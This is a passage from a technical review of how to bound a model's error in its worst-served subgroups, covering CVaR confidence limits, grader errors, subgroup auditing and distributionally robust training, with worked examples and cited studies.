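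Even a model that qualifies for the certificate will often fail that test. If its true error rate is 1 in 20,000, half the rate allowed, it has only a 22% chance of handling 30,000 requests without an error. To give this model a 90% chance of passing, she would have to test it on about 255,000 requests and accept up to 17 errors.

If she could identify one 0.1% community and sample from it directly, 29 requests with no errors would establish the same 10% limit for it. A random sample of 30,000 also contains about 30 requests from that community, but she can't tell which ones they are. All 30,000 answers therefore have to be right, because any errors could all belong to a single group of that size.

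### Limits for graded losses

Severity scores are harder to handle because CVaR then depends on the whole upper tail of the loss distribution. Several methods give limits without assuming a shape for that distribution.

The simplest method uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which puts a band of constant width around the observed distribution of losses. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) applies it to quantiles and CVaR. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) gives a one-sided version for CVaR, which it credits to Thomas and Learned-Miller. In effect, the analyst replaces a share Δ = √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) of the sample with the largest possible loss before computing CVaR, where δ is the permitted chance of being wrong. With 10,000 requests and δ = 0.05, Δ is 1.22% of the sample, which fills almost a quarter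 of the worst 5%. On the evaluator's right-or-wrong data, this method gives a limit of 64%, compared with the binomial limit of 45%.

Berk-Jones bands are narrower in the tail. They use the fact that, for a continuous loss, the share of the population below the i-th smallest sample value follows a known Beta distribution. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares both bands with a normal approximation to the sampling error of CVaR. The experiment used 10,000 prompts and toxicity scores for answers from LLaMA 2 7B, with a filter set to keep the CVaR of the scores below a target. All three methods met the target, and the normal approximation was the least conservative. However, its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, whereas the paper's introduction claims a finite-sample guarantee.

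That limitation shows up in practice. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, repeated a similar comparison 1,000 times on each of three tasks, with 200 calibration examples, a target for the worst 20% of cases and 90% nominal confidence. The normal approximation met the target in only about 84% of runs. Berk-Jones met it every time but was very cautious, with an average risk about 0.33 below the target of 0.4. A worse defect for a safety certificate is that the normal approximation gives an upper limit of zero when a test finds no errors, because the estimated standard error is then zero.

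Shi and colleagues' own method is based on how a future batch of losses might fall into the intervals between the calibration losses. It met the target in 93% to 96% of runs and cut the gap to between 0.08 and 0.14. But the proof is incomplete, because it treats all possible counts as equally likely given the calibration losses in hand, whereas the supporting theorem shows this only on average over calibration samples. The guarantee also applies to the loss in a finite future batch rather than the loss under P. Until someone repairs the proof, the method is better suited to monitoring than to certification.

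A sounder route is to reduce CVaR to an ordinary average. Since CVaR is a minimum over the threshold η, any fixed η gives an upper limit. If the evaluator fixes η before she looks at the test data, the excess (loss − η)₊ is just a bounded quantity with an unknown mean, and an upper confidence limit u on that mean gives

CVaR ≤ η + u/α.

In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the same formula to control the toxicity of a language model's answers while the data drift. Their method adjusts the system as results arrive and controls the losses realised over a long run, so it doesn't replace a limit fixed before release.

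The best current choice for u appears to be a bound that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005. The analyst adds to the sample one imaginary observation with the largest possible value, gives the n + 1 values random weights drawn uniformly from all weights that sum to 1, and takes the 95th percentile of the weighted average. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) presented an equivalent interval but only conjectured its coverage, which Vlassis and Thomas proved in 2026. In *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible*, Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) show that Gaffke's bound reduces to Clopper-Pearson when the data are all zeros and ones, and that in large samples the interval is as narrow as the usual normal interval. In their simulations it was the shortest of the intervals they compared in every setting. "Inadmissible" means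 that a slightly better rule exists, but they have not yet found one that is useful for samples of realistic size.

In the earlier example, a dialect group making up 5% of requests has a loss of 0.3 on every answer and everyone else has a loss of 0.1, so the true CVaR is 0.3. Suppose a sample of 10,000 contains exactly 500 requests from the group. With η fixed at 0.2, Gaffke's bound leads to a limit of 0.31, while the DKW method gives 0.47. A poor choice of η makes the limit looser but still valid. Setting η to 0.5 gives a limit of just over 0.5, and setting it to 0 gives a vacuous limit above 1. A few hundred separately graded requests are enough to choose a sensible η, which is the 95th percentile of their losses. She can also fix five values of η in advance, compute each limit at 99% confidence, and report the lowest.

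Some methods control CVaR directly instead of giving a high-probability bound. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) does this, and requires losses that are monotonic in a tuning parameter. This is useful for setting a filter, but it doesn't give the evaluator a confidence statement about the particular model and sample they have to certify.

### Reading the bound at several group sizes

An evaluator will often want to report limits for several values of α, or to choose α after seeing the results. Under 0-1 loss she can do either, because all the limits follow from one statement, that the error rate is at most 2.25%, and they are all true if it is. Her data support limits of 4.5% for groups of half the requests, 11% for groups of 20%, 22% for groups of 10% and 45% for groups of 5%, with 95% confidence in all of them together. She can also start from a 10% limit and find the smallest group it covers,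 which is 22.5% of requests.

For graded losses, the DKW and Berk-Jones bands have the same property. Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that this also makes them loose, because they must hold for every weighting of the tail at once. A Gaffke limit with one fixed η can be read at every α too, because only the division by α changes, but it is tight only near the group size for which η was chosen. In the dialect example, η = 0.2 gives a limit of 0.47 for 2% groups, whose true worst case is still 0.3. If she uses a different η for each of four group sizes, computing each limit at 98.75% confidence keeps the chance that any of them fails to at most 5%.

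### Many requests from one user

All these limits assume that requests are independent. Ming and colleagues stress that the proof for Gaffke's bound does not extend to weaker conditions, and the same is true of the binomial limit. Requests in real logs are not independent whenever one person sends many of them, because a user whose dialect or subject confuses the model will probably encounter several errors.

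Suppose the 10,000 requests came from 500 users who sent 20 each, and the model fails either all of a user's requests or none. The 200 errors then come from ten users. The upper limit on the overall error rate is 3.4%, and the limit for 5% groups rises from 45% to 67%. If errors on the same user's requests instead have a correlation of only 0.1, the sampling variance is 2.9 times as large as under independence, and the limit for 5% groups is about 48%.

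The evaluator can handle dependence between a user's requests by treating the user as the unit. She draws users at random, takes the same number of requests from each, and applies Gaffke's bound to the users' average losses. These averages lie between 0 and 1 and are independent, however similar each user's requests are to one another. For graded losses, she averages (loss − η)₊ within each user instead. Taking equal numbers of requests changes P, because heavy users no longer count for more, so she should state in the certificate that the population weights users equally. If she wants heavy users to keep their weight, she needs a method for ratios of averages.

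### Reusing the test set

Theorem 2 and the confidence limits above apply to a model chosen without looking at the test data. If a developer scores 20 candidates on the same requests and releases the best, its measured error is probably too low. When the candidates are fixed in advance, the developer can correct for this by dividing the 5% by 20 and computing every limit at 99.75% confidence. For 200 errors in 10,000 requests, this raises the limit from 45% to 49%. For 0.1% groups, it doubles the number of error-free requests required from 30,000 to 60,000.

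Fixing a model's mistakes and testing it again on the same requests is much more dangerous. A developer who sees the failures can correct just those answers, so a second run with no errors is no evidence about P. No way of dividing the 5% fixes this, because the new model depends on the sample. Duchi and Namkoong prove a version of their theorem that holds simultaneously for all models in a class, but the margin grows with the size of the class. In their example of a smooth class with d parameters, the term 2 log n becomes 2d log(2n), which is too large to be useful for a large network.

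Using a fresh sample for every revision avoids the problem. If that is too expensive, the evaluator can keep the test requests secret and tell the developer only whether the model passed. Testing stops at the first pass, so before each new revision the developer has seen only failures and could have planned the whole sequence beforehand. It is then enough to divide the 5% by the maximum number of attempts.

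Similarly, limits designed for a fixed sample size lose their stated confidence if she watches the results come in and stops as soon as the limit looks good. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) gives limits that remain valid whenever she stops, including versions for drawing without replacement from a finite log. These limits are usually somewhat wider than fixed-size limits at the same n.

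### Errors by the grader

An ambiguity set does not protect against wrong grades, because the worst distribution in the set can only give more weight to losses that the grader recorded. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, distinguish errors that arise after the analyst makes a decision, such as a shift in the population, from contamination of the data beforehand. DRO deals with the first kind of error, and measurement error is the second kind.

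Dividing by α magnifies grading errors. If an automated grader passes wrong answers to 1% of all requests, a measured error rate of 2% should be 3%, and the bound for 5% groups should be 60% instead of 40%. For groups of 0.1%, the division multiplies every missed error by 1,000. Wrongly failing good answers keeps the bound valid but makes it looser. A grader that fails one good answer in a thousand produces about 30 false errors in 30,000 requests, enough to push the bound for 0.1% groups to 100%. Since few answers fail, people can recheck all of the failures.

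Errors the grader misses are harder to count because they are scattered among thousands of passed answers. The evaluator can have people check a random sample of those answers. Suppose they check 1,000 of the 9,800 and find no mistakes. She splits the allowed 5% chance that a limit is wrong equally between two limits. The share of requests the grader fails is then at most 2.29%, and the share of passed answers that are wrong is at most 0.37%. Together, these limits give an overall error rate of at most 2.65% and a limit of 53% for 5% groups.

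For the 0.1% certificate, the automated grader would save almost no checking. The combined limit has to stay below 1 in 10,000, so people would have to check more than 30,000 passed answers and find no mistakes. Chen and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by calibrating on the scores they treat as human ratings and using the machine scorer only to filter answers. A poor machine scorer then makes an acceptable answer harder to find but does not invalidate the limit. To test this, they used one toxicity model in place of the human raters and a deliberately biased version of it as the machine scorer, so the experiment does not account for mistakes by human raters.

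## Restricting the groups to recorded attributes

The evaluator's certificate so far allows an error rate of up to 45% in a 5% group, because the group could contain every error. She can get a much lower limit by covering only groups that differ from the rest in facts she has recorded about each request, such as its language or topic. These facts are the *recorded attributes*, Z.

Suppose she records only whether a request is in a common language or a less common one. Requests in common languages make up 90% of the total and have an error rate of 1.5%. The other 10% have an error rate of 6.5%, so the average is still 2%. If a group can differ from the population only in its mix of languages, the worst 5% group consists entirely of requests in less common languages and has an error rate of 6.5%, compared with 40% when there was no restriction.

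Let μ(Z) be the *conditional error*, the average loss among requests with the same recorded attributes Z. A group may have any mix of attributes possible for a share of at least α of the population, but among requests with the same attributes, its average loss must equal the population's. The worst such group's average loss is the CVaR of μ(Z) instead of the raw loss.

How far the restriction lowers the limit depends on the choice of Z. If Z is the same for every request, the limit is the 2% average. If Z contains the whole request and the correct answer, and the model always answers a given request in the same way, the limit is 40%, as it was without the restriction.

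### When a few categories are enough

With only two categories, the evaluator can use an existing method. Suppose 9,000 of her requests are in common languages, with 135 errors, and 1,000 are in less common languages, with 65 errors. The Clopper-Pearson upper limits on the two error rates, each at 97.5% confidence, are 1.8% and 8.2%. So with 95% confidence, no group that differs only in its mix of these two categories has an error rate above 8.2%, whatever its size.

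This stops working as categories multiply. Twenty languages and fifty topics make 1,000 combinations, with an average of ten requests each. Even if all ten answers in one combination are right, the upper limit on its error rate is 63% once she divides the 5% chance of a wrong limit among all the combinations. A continuous attribute, such as the length of a prompt, has no natural categories.

### Estimating the worst group with a fitted model

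For these cases, Li and colleagues train a second model to predict the loss from the attributes, so that the estimate for each request also uses data from similar requests. Their procedure has seven steps.

1. Split the graded requests at random into K equal parts, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside. On the others, fit a model μ̂ that predicts the loss from Z with the smallest squared error. Any regression method will do.
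3. Find the cut-off that separates the highest α share of predictions from the rest. This step uses attributes but no grades, so ungraded requests can help.
4. In the fold set aside, average the highest α share of predictions.
5. Correct that average. For each request in the fold with a prediction at or above the cut-off, subtract the prediction from the actual loss. Add up the differences, divide by α times the size of the fold, and add the result to the average from step 4.
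6. Repeat with each fold set aside in turn, and average the K results. Statisticians call this rotation *cross-fitting*.
7. Estimate the variance σ² of a single request's contribution. An approximate 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96σ/√n.

Step 5 *debiases* the estimate. Regression models tend to pull extreme predictions towards the average, so they usually underestimate the worst group's error. Suppose the requests above the cut-off have an average predicted error of 5%, but the assistant got 6.5% of them wrong. The correction adds 1.5 points, raising the estimate to 6.5%.

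If the cut-off selects exactly a share α of the fold, the predictions cancel, and the estimate is the observed error rate among the selected requests. The fitted model affects it only through how it ranks requests. With 33 errors among 500 selected requests, the estimate is 6.6%. The one-sided 95% upper limit is about 8.4%, provided predictions vary little within the selected set.

### What the theorems require

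In their first theorem, Li and colleagues show that the estimate is approximately normally distributed around the true value, with an error that shrinks as n^(−1/2). The fitted model can converge more slowly, provided its largest error shrinks faster than n^(−1/3). When n is 10,000, n^(−1/3) is 4.6 percentage points, more than twice the assistant's average error rate. The condition concerns what happens as n grows, so the evaluator cannot use it to determine whether 10,000 requests are enough.

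The theorem also requires that values of μ(Z) not be tied at the cut-off. The two-language example breaks this condition because all the less common languages share one value. The cut-off then selects the whole 10% when only half of it fits into a 5% group, which doubles the correction. If the model predicted 5% for these languages instead of 6.5%, the procedure would return 8%. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) proposes a closely related method and breaks such ties by adding a little random noise to each prediction.

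Two further theorems hold at every sample size when losses are bounded, but their margins are proportional to 1/α. In both, a typical error of e in the fitted model can add as much as 2e/α to the margin. At α = 5%, an error of one percentage point can add 40 points. One theorem bounds e through the complexity of the class of models that the evaluator fits. The other uses performance on held-out data instead of complexity, so it applies to large neural networks, but it adds a term that shrinks only as n^(−1/4). With two folds, 10,000 requests and 95% confidence, that term is 8.4 if its unspecified constant is 1, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take about eight trillion requests. Both margins also include the distance between the true μ and the best model in the class, which nobody can observe.

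Some loss of accuracy for small groups is unavoidable. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes a proof that every estimator of CVaR has a worst-case error of order at least 1/√(αn). Moving from 5% groups to 1% groups therefore requires at least five times as much data for the same worst-case accuracy. If the error grew as 1/α, the same move would require 25 times as much.

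### A poor fit makes the limit too low

The corrected estimate is essentially the error rate of one selected group, which cannot exceed that of the worst group of the same size. The procedure therefore tends to underestimate worst-group error if the fitted model ranks requests badly. A model that ranked them at random would select 500 requests with about ten errors. The evaluator would see an estimate of 2% with a narrow confidence interval, and could not tell from the interval that the ranking was bad.

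Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, proves a version of this result for the people who gain least from a policy. When the fitted model is wrong, his estimator overstates how well the worst-affected group does. He counts this as an advantage, because an estimate that still shows harm is then good evidence of harm. The evaluator instead wants to rule out a bad group, and a low estimate of worst-group error may only mean that her model failed to find one, although a high estimate is good evidence that one exists.

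Both teams that developed the method for machine learning saw this risk. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that a smooth fit can hide small regions of high loss. Li and colleagues found that their fitted model underestimated an image classifier's largest losses, and left a thorough study of 0-1 loss to future work. Their estimate did converge to the right answer in a simulation, but the simulation used a single attribute, a graded loss and groups of 30%, so it gives little evidence about 5% groups when answers are either right or wrong.

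### The dispute over debiasing

Li and colleagues say that Subbaswamy and colleagues' estimator is not debiased and that their proof contains important errors. Li and colleagues find the best threshold η in the CVaR formula again on each held-out fold, whereas Subbaswamy and colleagues reuse the η estimated on the other folds. Li and colleagues argue that reusing η requires a further correction for errors in its estimate.

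The algebra appears to favour Subbaswamy and colleagues. Both estimators use

η + (1/α) × average of (μ̂(Z) − η)₊ + the correction from step 5.

Raising η by a small amount d raises the first term by d. It lowers the second by d times the share of requests above the threshold, divided by α. At the right threshold that share is α, so the two changes cancel, leaving only an error proportional to d². Suppose μ(Z) is spread evenly between 0 and 10% and α is 5%. The right threshold is 9.5% and the CVaR is 9.75%. A threshold 0.1 points too high gives 9.76%, and one 0.2 points too high gives 9.79%. Small errors in μ̂ cancel in a similar way between the second term and the correction.

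This argument holds only if there are no ties, which Li and colleagues also assume. They also object that the proof cites a theorem about optimisation problems for a formula that contains no optimisation. Even if that is a flaw in the proof, it does not make the estimator biased. Kallus also treats the threshold as a separate estimated quantity and proves that small errors in it have no first-order effect. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) notes that a debiased estimator can be built either by optimising over the threshold or by inserting an estimated quantile.

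Three members of the original team used the method again, with new co-authors, in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes the estimator without discussing the criticism and refers readers to the earlier paper for details. For the evaluator, the quality of the ranking matters more than the dispute, because both estimates are too low when the fitted model misses the worst group.

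The original paper also includes a check on real data, using a model that diagnoses sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The team had data from 10,000 patients at a hospital that ordered a certain lab test for 11% of them. They estimated the model's accuracy under the worst change in test orders, keeping the mix of demographics and disease fixed. At a second hospital, which ordered the test for 23% of patients, the model's accuracy was close to the worst-case estimate at that rate. This is encouraging, but the check covers only one model and two hospitals in the same network.

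Restricting the attributes does not guarantee realistic groups either. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives a medical example in which, in the worst case, doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones.

### The smallest group that passes

As before, the evaluator can also start from an acceptable error rate and find the smallest group share for which the model meets it. Li and colleagues call this share α\* and describe it as a certificate of robustness. A smaller α\* is better. The worst-case loss never rises as groups get larger, so the evaluator can find α\* by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie.

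In the two-language example, the worst group with a share α of at least 10% contains all the less common languages and has an error rate of 1.5% + 0.5%/α. For a target of 5%, α\* is 14.3%, compared with 40% without the restriction. For a target of 10%, every group defined by language meets the target, however small. Lambros and Melo use a similar inversion in economics, where an analyst chooses a level of loss, such as falling below the poverty line, and bounds the share of people whom a policy harms that badly.

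Li and colleagues compute α\* from the fitted predictions without the correction in step 5, which can badly overstate robustness. If the model predicted 5% for the less common languages and 1.67% for the others, α\* for a 5% target would be zero instead of 14.3%. A more careful evaluator would choose a list of group sizes in advance and compute the corrected estimate and its upper confidence limit at each. She would start with the largest size, move down while the limit stays below the target, and report the last size that passed. Because she stops at the first failure, she does not need to divide the 5% significance level among the sizes.

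### Two studies with real data

The warfarin study shows how far worst-group loss can exceed the average even when groups differ only in recorded attributes. Li and colleagues used records of 4,788 patients whose doctors had found the right dose by trial and error. They compared linear regression, ridge regression, random forests and XGBoost (a method that combines many decision trees), and measured each model's squared error in predicting the square root of the dose. Z included every feature available to the models, such as age, race, genetic markers and medical history.

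The four models performed about equally well at every group size, which supports choosing the simplest. But the loss in the worst 5% group was up to six times the average, and could in principle have been twenty times the average if groups were unrestricted. The published error bars reflect variation over 50 random seeds, so they do not show how much the results would change with different patients.

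The second study examined whether worst-group loss could predict which model would do best on future data. The models sorted satellite images into 62 kinds of land use. Three of the four were standard image networks, one of which (IRM) was trained with a penalty meant to make it stable across regions and periods. The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, came from a model pre-trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The team compared the models on images from 2002–2013 and then tested them on 22,108 images from 2016–2018.

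| Model | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Loss, 2002–2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Loss, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, Africa, 2016–2018 | Loss, Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

On the earlier images, DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss. CLIP WiSE-FT had a much lower worst-group loss when Z consisted of location, region, year and cloud cover, and the gap widened as groups became smaller. It also performed best on the later images, both overall and in Africa.

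The comparison was partly artificial because the team deliberately rescaled CLIP WiSE-FT's confidence until its average loss, originally 1.6 and well below the others, was as bad as the worst of them. Without the rescaling, comparing average losses would have picked the same model. The study shows that worst-group loss can contain information that the average lacks, but not that it usually changes the choice. It also tested a ranking of models rather than a numerical limit. Every model got worse on the later images, and the later African images included many residential buildings of kinds that had been rare before.

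### Differences that the attributes miss

Restricting groups to Z makes the strong assumption that people with the same recorded attributes get equally good answers. The earlier model makes all 200 of its errors on a dialect group that sends 5% of the requests, so that group's error rate is 40%. If the evaluator records language but not dialect, and everyone writes in English, the conditional error given Z is 2% for every request. The limit for every group defined by Z is therefore also 2%, before any allowance for sampling. This limit is correct for the groups it covers, but it doesn't cover the dialect speakers.

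The guarantee covers some groups that nobody has named. If Z includes language, topic and prompt length, the guarantee covers people who ask long legal questions in Tamil. It cannot cover groups that differ in an unrecorded attribute that affects the error rate.

In Kallus's job-counselling example, whether he found harm depended on the list of attributes. He used data from a French experiment to study a hypothetical switch from privately run to publicly run counselling for unemployed people. The switch would have raised the overall share who found work within six months by 1.22 percentage points, although the confidence interval included zero. With a long list of recorded characteristics, he found at 90% confidence that a group of 56% of participants would do worse. With only age, high-school dropout status, African national origin and residence in the Paris region, he found no significant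 harm.

His bounds also let the evaluator ask how bad a hidden group could be. Suppose that, among people with the same recorded attributes, error rates have a standard deviation of at most s across hidden groups. Adapted to losses, one of his theorems says that the worst group defined by both recorded and hidden traits has an average loss of at most

minimum over η of { η + (1/(2α)) × average of [ μ(Z) − η + √((μ(Z) − η)² + s²) ] }.

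In the two-language example with α at 5%, the limit rises from 6.5% to 8.4% if s is one percentage point, and to about 16% if s is three points. In the dialect example s is 8.7 points, and the formula gives the full 40%.

The evaluator cannot learn s from Z, but she can gather some evidence about it, for example by asking a random sample of pilot users about their dialect, education or disabilities and comparing error rates among people with the same recorded attributes. In a sample of 1,000 requests, about 50 would come from the dialect speakers and about 20 of those would get wrong answers, a rate she would probably notice. The survey finds only the traits she thinks to ask about, so any value of s she puts in the certificate remains an assumption.

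### Choosing attributes for text

For a language model, Z can include the language, topic and length of a prompt, along with what the service has recorded about the user. It can also include an *embedding*, a list of numbers that another model computes from the text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An embedding might reflect differences in style that no one has labelled.

The evidence for embeddings is limited. Li and colleagues say that Z can be a natural-language description, and their theorem based on held-out performance is meant for such cases. In the satellite study, they added embeddings of the 62 land-use class names to Z. This did not noticeably worsen the worst-case loss or change the ranking of the models. But 62 class names are far simpler than millions of user prompts.

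Prompt embeddings built to capture meaning may discard the differences in spelling and grammar that distinguish second-language writers. An embedding detailed enough to identify individual prompts, however, makes the class of groups almost unrestricted, so the true worst case is again close to 40%. A model fitted to only 200 errors can't learn such fine distinctions and will probably return a much lower number.

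The evaluator can still use embeddings to check whether her chosen attributes miss an important source of error. They do if a model fitted to embeddings identifies a group containing 5% of requests with an error rate of 15% in held-out data, while no group defined by her attributes has an error rate above 6.5%. She can then read the requests in the identified group and look for what they have in common.

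Subbaswamy and colleagues automated this last step in 2024. They studied a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 hospital stays and 91 features. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a patient who deteriorates above one who does not. AUROC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the worst 5%. A second algorithm described the worst 10% in simple rules and produced 13 subgroups, such as patients with both anaemia and nonspecific lung disease, for whom AUROC was 0.81. An exhaustive search through 34,716 combinations found 748 poorly served subgroups, including all 13. In simulations with one planted subgroup, the second algorithm found it 83% of the time and the slower exhaustive search 95%, so either method can miss a poorly served subgroup.

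### Auditing a defined class of groups

A different approach is to specify a large class of groups in advance and compute a separate limit on each group's error. The class might contain every combination of language, topic and country, or every range of prompt lengths. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) shows how to make all these limits hold simultaneously with a chosen confidence, even for some infinite classes.

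The method uses the bootstrap, which simulates sampling error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. For each new sample, the auditor computes how much each group's error rate changes from its original value, scales that change according to the group's size, and records the largest scaled change. The 95th percentile of these largest changes sets the margin for every group. Because groups overlap and their error rates move together, the margin can be smaller than if the auditor divided the allowed 5% chance of failure equally among the groups.

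Smaller groups get wider margins. With the settings Cherian and Candès recommend, a group a quarter the size has twice the margin, down to a minimum size the auditor chooses. Below that size, halving the group quadruples the margin. The stated confidence becomes exact only as the sample grows, so the method does not replace exact limits when there are only a few categories.

They applied a related method to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Using records of 6,781 people, they searched 58 groups defined by race, gender and age for those in which the tool wrongly labelled people as high-risk at a rate more than five percentage points above average. They kept the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups to 10%. That standard suits an auditor looking for problems, but a certificate needs the stricter standard that all the bounds are correct at once.

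Li and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work by Kearns and colleagues and by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, which also starts from a structured class of subgroups but aims to equalise performance across it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use *multicalibration*, which requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies in every group in the class. This does not limit error. For example, if half the members of a group reoffend and a model gives each of them a 50% chance, it is perfectly calibrated for that group but cannot tell its members apart. Multicalibration could still help the evaluator if she applied it to μ̂, because her predicted error rates would then be right on average for every group in the class.

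Auditing a defined class gives the evaluator an error limit for each named group and doesn't depend on a fitted model to find the worst one. But it covers fewer groups than the CVaR of μ(Z), which allows any mix of attributes above the minimum share. With 10,000 requests and only 200 errors, she would do best to base her certificate on a short list of categories fixed in advance, and to use fitted models and embeddings to search for groups the list misses. If the search finds one, she can add it to the list and test it on fresh data.

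## Training a model to lower the bound

The evaluator's data support an error limit of 45% for groups that make up 5% of users, far above the 10% she wanted. The developer can respond by retraining the model with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the worst-case bound instead of the average loss. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, the developer can lower the bound only by lowering the average error rate, which ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) already tries to do. DRO can help more when the loss is graded or when the certificate covers only groups defined by recorded attributes. In those cases the developer can accept slightly worse results for most users to get much better results for the worst-off.

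### The algorithm

Developers rarely train a model on error scores of zero and one, because a tiny change to the model's parameters usually leaves every score unchanged. They use a smooth substitute such as log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Hashimoto and colleagues minimise the chi-square bound on such a loss as follows.

1. Choose the smallest group share α. With the smallest sufficient radius, the constant c in the chi-square formula is √(1/α).
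2. Fix a threshold η and train the model to minimise the average of (loss − η)₊².
3. Compute η + c × √(that average).
4. Repeat with other thresholds and keep the model with the lowest result.

Step 2 needs only a small change to ordinary training code. At each update, the code multiplies each example's usual gradient by twice that example's excess loss. If η is 0.5, an example with a loss of 0.4 has no effect, and one with a loss of 2.5 gets ten times the weight of one with a loss of 0.7. For simple models whose loss is convex in the parameters, the result of step 3 is convex in η, so the developer can find the best threshold by repeatedly narrowing an interval. For a neural network, she tries several values, as with any other training setting.

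Fixing η also makes the method suitable for large datasets. The quantity in step 2 is an ordinary average, so a small random batch gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient. Duchi and Namkoong instead compute the worst-case weights over the whole training set before every update, on datasets of roughly 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Computing the weights within each batch takes less computation but introduces bias. For a model with a 2% error rate, CVaR at 5% is 40%, but computing it within batches of 20 examples gives only 33% on average. The bias shrinks as batches grow, and with batches of 100 the average is 39.6%. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) lists work by Levy and colleagues (2020) among the scalable algorithms of this kind with theoretical guarantees.

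### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to protect a minority group over many rounds of retraining. In their model of a service, each group's size in the next round equals the number of its users who stay plus a constant number of newcomers, and fewer users stay when the group's loss is higher. Each round of retraining uses data from the current users.

Even a perfectly fair starting point can be unstable. Suppose half the users want the answer −1 and half want +1, the loss is the answer's squared distance from what they want, and a fraction e^(−loss) of them stay. ERM returns the average, 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the average moves towards it and its members stay more often. The imbalance then grows by about 10% per round until the service caters to one group only.

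One simulation used two equally large groups of points that a single straight line could classify well. The best line for one group classified the other no better than chance. Logistic regression trained by ERM was accurate for both groups at first, but after about 300 rounds its accuracy on the group that had shrunk was falling rapidly in most runs. With DRO and a smallest group share of 20%, accuracy on that group stayed at about 80%. It was 75% even when the group made up only 1% of the data.

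They also tested an autocomplete system. They trained simple next-word models on 366,361 tweets, varying the share written in African-American English from 10% to 90%, with one ERM and one DRO model for each of five mixes. Each of 1,000 online workers copied out ten tweets in one of two dialects using one of the ten models, rated the experience from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system. The team used the answers to simulate how the user base would change. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 70% to 85%, but left the majority slightly worse off. However, the workers copied assigned tweets rather than writing in their own dialect, and nobody actually left a service.

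The majority can lose much more accuracy than this. In *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022) simulated people who change their own features in response to the current classifier. One group made up 80% of the data, and no straight line could classify both groups well. After 30 rounds with the mildest response, DRO had raised the minority's accuracy from 54% to 67%, but the majority's had fallen from 89% to 69% and overall accuracy from 83% to 68%. They also prove that repeated DRO training converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to each change in the model. In an experiment with credit data, neither method converged when the response was very strong.

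### Typewritten digits and dog breeds

Duchi and Namkoong trained classifiers on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with up to 10% replaced by typewritten ones. A standard network supplied the features, and only the final layer was trained with DRO. Their radius of 50 equals 100 when the divergence is defined without the factor of one half, so the ball covers groups down to about 1% of the data. The table gives error rates on typewritten test digits.

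| Typewritten share in training | All digits, ERM | All digits, DRO | Digit 9, ERM | Digit 9, DRO | Digit 6, ERM | Digit 6, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.4% | 16.8% | 30.1% | 26.0% | 35.6% | 38.4% |
| 0.1% | 12.1% | 10.4% | 22.0% | 17.0% | 21.1% | 14.3% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 10.7% | 5.8% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 0.4% |

DRO mostly helped, especially on difficult digits, and accuracy on handwritten digits fell by at most 0.2 points. Adding data helped more. Going from 6 typewritten images per digit to 60 halved the ERM error rate, whereas switching from ERM to DRO with 6 images lowered the error rate by about a seventh. With no typewritten images, DRO made almost no difference overall and did worse than ERM on the digit 6.

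In another experiment, Duchi and Namkoong classified photographs of dogs into 120 breeds, counting an answer as correct if the right breed was among the model's five best guesses. Accuracy on the hardest breed was 17% with DRO and 3% with ERM. Overall accuracy was also higher with DRO, at 38% compared with 28%, which would not normally be expected from a method that trades average performance for worst-case performance. They suspect that DRO also reduced overfitting. The expected trade was clearer in a test on crime rates in American communities, where DRO gave much smaller maximum errors and similar or slightly higher median errors.

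### When DRO leaves the classifier unchanged

Hu and colleagues argue that DRO training often has no useful effect in classification. They consider a classifier that can represent any function, trained on unlimited data with a standard loss. For this classifier, minimising the worst case over an f-divergence ball can produce the same predictions as minimising the average, namely the most probable label for every input. The classifier can choose each answer separately, so it never has to do worse on one kind of request to do better on another.

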